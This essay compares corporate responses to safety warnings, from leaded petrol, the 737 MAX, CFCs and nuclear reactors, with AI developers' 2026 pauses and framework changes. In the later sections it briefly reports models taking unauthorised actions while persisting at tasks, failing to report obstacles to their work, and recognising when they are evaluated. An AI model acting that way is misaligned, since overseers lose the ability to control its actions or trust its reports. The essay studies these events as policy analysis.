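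In October 1924, the lead additive in petrol poisoned workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the US Surgeon General held a conference on it. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, calls the conference the "one day trial" of leaded petrol. Many experts there warned that the fuel would damage public health.

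The most accurate warning had come a month earlier from Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes his prediction that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The deaths at Bayway had drawn attention to a different danger, that of handling the concentrated additive. The companies could treat this as a factory problem and fix it with better ventilation and stricter procedures.

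The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study a poison whose effects Henderson expected to take years to appear. It examined about 250 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also said that wider use might be more dangerous and that the government should keep investigating. Ethyl went back on sale that year. The government did not follow up, and for decades most of the research on leaded petrol came from scientists paid by the industry.

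Alcohol also stopped knock, and GM's engineers had tested it. But any distiller could make alcohol, whereas GM held patents on using lead and could collect money from every gallon. The patents were probably not the only reason for choosing lead. A few grams of lead treated a gallon of petrol, but an alcohol blend might need to be at least a tenth alcohol, and oil companies had little wish to replace that much of their own product. Still, the firms best able to develop a safer fuel would have gained no exclusive advantage from it.

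Regulators began removing lead from petrol about half a century after the warning. The Nation, an American magazine, estimated that leaded petrol exposed about 68 million young children in the United States to toxic levels of lead between 1927 and 1987. By the 1970s car makers needed catalytic converters to meet emission limits, and lead ruined the platinum in them. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it now had more to gain from unleaded petrol than from leaded.

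According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that somebody would invent a catalytic converter that tolerated lead, so it also ordered lead reductions on health grounds. It had first proposed a health rule in 1972, when few published studies supported one. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the agency read the Clean Air Act as letting it act without irrefutable evidence of harm. Under that reading, sceptics no longer had to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous, as they had in 1926. The industry challenged the rules in court and lost.

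### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was leaning towards a new plane, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial division told staff that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old one. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a version of its existing 737 with new engines. One analyst put the development cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

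The new engines were larger and sat further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again and again while the pilots tried to raise it.

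People inside Boeing saw parts of the danger years before the crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) collects their emails and test results. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an employee asked whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. He later testified that he told the head of the 737 programme the military would stop production over such problems, and that the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

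Pierson was worried about rushed work on the production line, which the committee does not blame for the crashes. The warnings about MCAS were more specific, but they didn't reach everyone who needed them. The chief project engineer approved a more powerful version in 2016 without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed hadn't heard about the redesign.

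Pilot training is the clearest link between competition and these decisions. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Minutes from 2013 show that Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training.

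By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, had estimated its profit at $12 million to $15 million per plane, so the loss equalled the profit on roughly 1,300 to 1,600 planes. Avoiding a $400 million payment would have been worthwhile only if it added less than about 2 percentage points to the chance of such a loss. Boeing also feared losing customers to Airbus, which gave it more reason to stay silent, but it's hard to believe that anyone did this calculation and chose silence. The people avoiding simulator training had a target that didn't take the chance of a crash into account.

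Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The crash was a clear warning. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, that would average one crash every two or three years, with fewer at first while the fleet was small. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the United States did.

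The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". The emails and minutes are harder to dismiss than the staff's judgements about motive. They show schedule and cost pressure, including a countdown clock in the programme's conference room. They can't show that Boeing would have used two sensors if it hadn't been competing with Airbus, since engineers make bad assumptions without competition too. There were also failures outside Boeing. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew regained control of the same plane by switching off the stabiliser's electric motor, but the captain did not write this down for the next crew.

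Airbus had to get its planes certified too, so Boeing was not competing with a rival that could ignore the rules. But the FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who answered said they felt undue pressure.

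### CFCs

GM's laboratories also developed CFCs. They were cheap and non-toxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where their chlorine would destroy the ozone that blocks dangerous ultraviolet light.

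DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It also lobbied against regulation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Some of DuPont's customers acted before it did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other consumer companies followed. The US government then banned most aerosol uses, but European governments refused to go as far. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market, as the race models would predict for a country that holds back alone. The lost sales also left DuPont with too many factories and thin profits, which made CFCs easier to give up later.

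In the early 1980s, new studies lowered the forecast loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding its search for alternatives to CFCs. It had already found several. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, DuPont identified the leading one in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the alternatives cost more, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs were legal.

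British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers still disagreed about the cause, but the public was alarmed, and DuPont's managers thought strict American rules were coming. In 1986 the company publicly backed international limits. Its European competitors feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a rule that would hurt everyone else. DuPont did expect to profit, and the danger to the ozone layer was also real.

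Many companies made CFCs, but few had the expertise to make the substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times as much. Most buyers would hardly notice the increase. For example, if the refrigerant makes up 0.5% of the price of a refrigerator, one that costs seven times as much adds 3% to the price. DuPont, one of the few companies that could make the substitutes, therefore stood to gain if governments banned CFCs everywhere. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances between environmentalists and companies that stand to gain "coalitions of the green and the greedy".

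The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. To keep countries from staying out and taking over the market, it required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and it provided for later bans on imports of goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, a producer outside the treaty had fewer places to sell. In the two-developer game, this is like cutting the share of the prize that a lone racer can keep. Developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem, got extra time and later a fund to help pay for the change. It's hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because nearly every country joined and members seldom had to use them. DuPont certainly cared about competition, and backed the treaty only after American officials assured it that the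 terms would not favour European producers.

DuPont still resisted going further. In March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the US Senate that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*). Later that month an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont said that it would phase out CFCs entirely and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, that the treaty's 50% cut was not enough. The company presented this as following the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think it really made the decision in 1986, when the science was less certain and the commercial case was already good. Smith (1998) points out that DuPont went on making CFCs into the 1990s while it tried to sell the replacements.

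DuPont didn't get everything it wanted from the switch. Electronics companies started cleaning circuit boards with water instead of waiting for a substitute, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs. But the treaty worked, and by 2010 countries had phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, later came under the same treaty. Its producers had no profitable replacement to sell, and they fought the ban. American farmers depended on the pesticide, and the United States pushed for exemptions. The treaty and its trade rules covered both chemicals, so the most likely reason their producers behaved so differently is the difference in what they stood to gain.

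### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted, though very little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake, but without damage. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it didn't do so before the Three Mile Island accident.

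After the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the idea to a panel President Carter appointed, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says the utilities incorporated INPO before that panel published its final report. The utilities probably expected closer oversight and preferred to help design it.

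INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other plants. A presentation hosted by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes how INPO gets companies to listen. Utilities help write the standards, but INPO has the final say. Its reports are confidential, so plants have less reason to hide their problems. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO raises the matter at higher levels of the company, up to the board, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown or the replacement of executives. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and the industry responded by strengthening it.

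A plant's rating also affects what it pays for insurance. Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, says a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, which requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their reactors.

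INPO's pressure on plant owners is backed by a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut plants down. INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years to improve. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. In 2010, when a commission was considering an industry body like INPO for offshore oil drilling, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation.

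It's less clear how much of the industry's later safety record is due to INPO. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in 2009 that no American commercial plant had injured a member of the public with radiation in more than 50 years, but that period includes more than 20 years before INPO existed. The regulator also tightened its own rules after 1979. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a football-sized hole that leaking acid had eaten in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it.

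The utilities also faced little competition. Most had a monopoly in their own area, so a careless operator couldn't take customers from a careful one, and a second meltdown might have closed every plant in the country. New companies may now test whether the system survives competition. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear startups are balking at joining INPO, although every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The startups compete for investors and early orders in a way the old utilities never did, but they may have other reasons for balking, such as the cost of joining.

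### Comparing the four

| | Leaded petrol | Boeing 737 MAX | CFCs | US reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the exclusive advantage? | GM and its partners, through patents | Airbus had the lead in fuel efficiency, and Boeing wanted to catch up | DuPont, which expected to lead in substitutes too | Hardly anyone |
| Who bore the harm? | Workers, then the public, especially children | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Everyone | People near the plant, and the whole industry |
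| How visible was the danger? | Obvious in factories, hidden in exhaust | Known to some at Boeing, obvious after the first crash | Disputed until the late 1980s | Obvious after the accident |
| Did a rule bind rivals? | Not until the 1970s | Yes, but Boeing staff did much of the checking | Yes, from 1987, with trade limits on outsiders | Yes, through INPO, insurers and the regulator |
| What changed the decision? | Catalytic converters and health rules | A second crash, and groundings abroad | The ozone hole, expected regulation and profitable substitutes | An accident that threatened every operator |

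Visible danger was not enough to make companies act. Five men died at Bayway and 189 people died on the Lion Air flight, and in each case the product was soon back in use or never left service. A rule that also bound rivals was not enough either, since Boeing was subject to one. The clearest difference is that the companies that acted had little to give up. DuPont expected to stay ahead after the switch, and the utilities had almost no competitive advantage to lose. With only four cases, other explanations remain possible.

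The companies that did heed warnings also acted late. The ozone layer was already thinning when DuPont agreed to stop making CFCs, and the utilities ignored the failure at Davis-Besse until the same kind of failure wrecked a reactor. DuPont gave up so little that its reversal barely counts as heeding a warning. Frontier AI developers are in a harder position than DuPont was, because nobody has a safer product that would let them keep their lead while giving up the dangerous one.

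### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of such histories, both called *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first, in 2001, covered 14 cases, and the second followed in 2013. The agency's main finding is that warnings often went unheeded for reasons other than ignorance. Its *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats the earlier volume's judgement that a lack of political will, when costs and benefits conflicted, seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. That fits Boeing and leaded petrol, as well as DuPont's change of policy in 1986, when the politics had shifted more than the science.

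Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second collection, addresses companies' common objection that acting on every warning would waste fortunes on imaginary dangers. According to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, the paper examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four clear ones. The four included the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Many of the other 84 were real dangers or cases in which scientists still disagreed.

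This is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily. It doesn't show that acting on a warning is nearly always worthwhile, although PreventionWeb presents it that way. A danger can be real but too small to justify the measures needed to avoid it, and an undecided case may turn out to be a false alarm. The collections also deal with health and the environment, where the usual mistake is to do too little. A list of chemical hazards would never include a false alarm like the missile gap, which led people to demand more weapons.

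A more basic problem is that these histories can't show how often companies heed warnings, and they probably make companies look worse than they are. Hansen and Tickner say that in most of the agency's cases, people had warnings and did nothing. That is to be expected, because the agency was looking for late lessons. If a company drops a chemical after a bad laboratory result, there are no victims, no lawsuit and no parliamentary inquiry, and usually nobody writes a history.

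A heeded warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards, because the harm never comes. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence that the sedative thalidomide was safe and refused to approve it, despite repeated pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. People know she was right because other countries allowed the drug, and thousands of babies there were born with severe deformities. If every country had refused it, people might remember thalidomide as a promising drug that an overcautious official kept off the market.

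## What have AI companies done when their own warnings went off?

Like DuPont with CFCs, frontier developers promised to act if evidence of danger appeared. Their safety frameworks are more detailed than DuPont's promise, so outsiders can compare what a company said it would do with what it did when a test or an incident gave warning of danger.

### Promises with a way out

Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies also allowed themselves to depart from their commitments if a rival was less careful.

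In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* itself sets conditions for this. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit publicly that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the rival's.

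Those conditions discourage OpenAI somewhat from using the clause, since the public admission would be embarrassing. But the condition about overall risk may get easier to meet as more dangerous models reach the market. Once customers can buy one without safeguards, a second may add less danger than the first did, and OpenAI would judge how much. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level. Even in ordinary decisions, the OpenAI group that judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough considers the danger already coming from other companies' models, and the exit clause's conditions don't apply there.

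Anthropic's exit clause is older. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, traces it through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This provision was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to pause as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

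On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

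Anthropic's other reason for the change was that its warning thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the danger was low, but the tests couldn't show that the danger was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, there are stronger models. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger expensive measures or even a pause.

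Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the danger is contained, but this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. It does not promise to delay if a careless rival is level with it or just behind, which is the situation it gave as its reason for the change. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

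The first of these promises is close to what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when it can see its rivals. Anthropic would use its lead to be more cautious, but it hasn't promised to let itself fall behind. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't have honoured. They still worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

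Anthropic's argument that a lone pause makes the world less safe holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it, and Anthropic is not an impartial judge of that. In Gan's model, catastrophe became less likely even when only one company slowed down.

### Models held back

The table places the main actions of 2026 on the scale from the first section: acknowledge (1), study (2), add a safeguard (3), delay (4) and stop (5).

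| When | What happened | Step | What the company gave up | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | 4 | About two months of general sales | No |
| August | OpenAI halts some work on Astra, pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | 3 and 4 | Research time and computing power | No |
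| September 12 | Four company leaders endorse pacing | 1 | Very little | Mostly |
| September 28 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 5 for that model, 4 in effect | A release planned for October | No |
| November 30 | Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period | 4 | Two weeks' use of each new top model in capabilities research | No, but longer waits do |
| November 30 | Anthropic delays a pretraining run by at least six weeks | 4 | Two or three days of progress, by one estimate | No |

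Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their own systems. On June 9 the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces the industry's later caution to Mythos. The danger was real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although the gain in finding flaws was less clear.

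Anthropic gave up some revenue by waiting, but it still had a good quarter, with more than $11.5 billion in sales from April to June. It didn't have to give up research time, because a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to help build the next one. As recursive self-improvement speeds up, a company therefore gives up much less by withholding a finished model than by not training it, but withholding also does less to slow the race.

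OpenAI also had a delay in June, but the government proposed it. The Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Anthropic had complained of this kind of ambiguity in February. OpenAI treated the warning as possibly real and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had volunteered the news of the delay.

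On August 18, OpenAI went further, disclosing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. It also kept a significant amount of other work on Astra paused until it could move that work to more secure systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any development over safety.

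OpenAI's new monitoring will continue after the pause ends, and the company estimates that it uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models themselves use to run. OpenAI had also fallen behind on updating its framework. In April 2025 it expected to do so before any of its models reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it was still promising an update, even though one of its models might already have reached that level.

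Anthropic didn't join the pause. It said its safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That now looks complacent, because Anthropic later found that its own models had been reckless.

So OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival did not, which neither player would do in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It could pause and stay in the race because the pause was short and covered only part of its work. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after OpenAI raised the alarm about it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that a still stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic's fear of falling behind may still be justified, because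 a few weeks of caution is a much smaller test than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

Some people doubted OpenAI's motives. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes internet users asking whether safety might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Siegler lists other cynical readings, including overspending and a shortage of computing power. OpenAI did run short of computing power in September and stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But heavy use of Astra after its release caused that shortage, so it's poor evidence of one in August.

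OpenAI also had good reason not to look slow. It took in $6.7 billion from April to June, far less than Anthropic, while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion. Altman reassured people that new models were still coming soon and said the pause would affect later releases. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the pause has affected them.

### September 12

Three days after Astra came out, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed "for much longer". Altman then told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On Saturday, September 12, the leaders of four companies spoke out within nine hours of each other.

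According to Berkowitz, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards "the right path forward", though the details needed working out.

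Judged as actions, these statements rank at the bottom of the scale. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's stock market flotation, giving safety work as a reason, but his post added no commitment. Amodei committed to accepting embedded evaluators whatever his rivals did. The other two steps in his plan require more than one company. First, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, which may require help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Those governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

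Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows by the same amount, nobody loses their place, so even a leader who would never slow down alone can sincerely support it. That makes a joint slowdown attractive, but it also makes the endorsements weak evidence, because they don't show what any of these leaders would give up to change the race. The four statements do suggest that they see the race as a coordination game, as Hassabis and Amodei had implied in January.

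Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, and he called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

Five days after that speech, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, which customers want, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The gist of the explanation from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

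This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer acting on a warning about how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. OpenAI also acted before release and set no condition about rivals. The timing invites some suspicion, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and the news first came out in *The Wall Street Journal*. But persistence combined with a disregard for limits had also been the problem in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had a serious reason to address it before the model reached the public.

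OpenAI gave up that model for good but continued the line of work, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the practical effect was closer to a delay of about a month than a stop. By OpenAI's account, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, and scored about the same on most of its alignment tests. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, which makes good scores harder to trust. OpenAI both set the standard and decided which of its models met it.

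By then the company had gone back to asking for shared rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and his colleagues called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want developers to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. In another statement, OpenAI promised to start on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". That removes the lack of government support as an excuse for waiting, although the standards still need rivals to take part.

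### What 14 days would buy

Anthropic announced two delays of its own on November 30. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It called this waiting period an experiment. It also said it would delay a pretraining run by at least six weeks.

Amodei has provided a standard for judging these steps. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

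The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan borrowed, estimated how long the new steps would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that can match the best human researchers at AI research, which lets a company automate that research fully. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates.

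| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This is likely because engineers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the late run with better ones. A waiting period, by contrast, takes away their best research tool. It also applies to each new model, and when a model is late to help build its successor, the successor is late too. This probably explains why the delay grows between the first milestone and the second.

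Each of these numbers is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is probably slightly low. The model behind these numbers can't account for how Anthropic might reinterpret "advances the frontier" if a wait became painful. If only Anthropic waits, another company could reach both milestones on its old schedule.

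Even so, four weeks is at most a thirteenth of the extra time Amodei thinks would make a large difference. The 60 to 90 days would come closer, but he proposes that length for legislation that would bind everybody.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made a cruder estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, so six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. His total is larger than Lifland's partly because he assumes that all progress stops during the waits, whereas Anthropic's staff can keep working with their previous model.

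Staff could also use a waiting period to look for faults in a new model before they let it work on the next one. Two weeks may be too short for that, since OpenAI took seven or eight weeks to go from the first sign of its agents' message board to the alarm in July. Lifland nonetheless calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. A company can't know which of its teams will find a way around the rule until it has tried waiting.

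### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and China

Much less is on record about the other developers. Hassabis proposed in July that a standards body test frontier models from across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea, according to Siegler. Siegler also thinks Google had fallen behind again by August. If so, a slowdown by the leaders would help Google catch up, and Google would give up less by supporting one than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

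In early August, Meta disclosed its own model's break-in and traced the cause to a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article Rep. Lieu's office posted on his website. The disclosure was an acknowledgement, and by itself it lost Meta only some reputation. Musk's three words on September 12 were also an acknowledgement, in this case for SpaceXAI.

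Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having a similar "we'd-better-stop moment". This is one American reporter's impression, and it may reflect how little Chinese developers say publicly about their safety decisions. Liu did describe OpenAI's pause in detail to Chinese readers, and ended the article by asking whether a frontier company would really put off training and releases for a risk nobody had fully measured while its competitors accelerated. A developer in second place has another reason not to respond, because warnings about the most capable models don't yet apply to its own.

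Public documents also reveal more about companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long sets of rules, so critics can catch them when they break or weaken one. A rival that publishes less could have scrapped a dangerous model or ignored an alarm without outsiders finding out.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread caution as well as recklessness. He accepts that a race to the bottom is real, but argues that a company that shows responsible practices are possible can create market pressure on others to copy them. His best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

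He admits that the leading company has more influence over the others, but that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

The spread of safety frameworks is good evidence for him. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of its own, and Williams and Freund count 11 imitators in all. Some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. Governments in California, New York and the European Union then began requiring frontier developers to publish frameworks, which no single company could have done.

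Mowshowitz objects that by competing to build the best model, Anthropic pushes others to race faster towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safeguards. He believes the best safeguards in the industry are still far from adequate, and if so, the harm outweighs the benefit. He also argues that Anthropic could take part in the race to the top without trying to build the best model, since Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story but suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the company they turned down about their real reasons.

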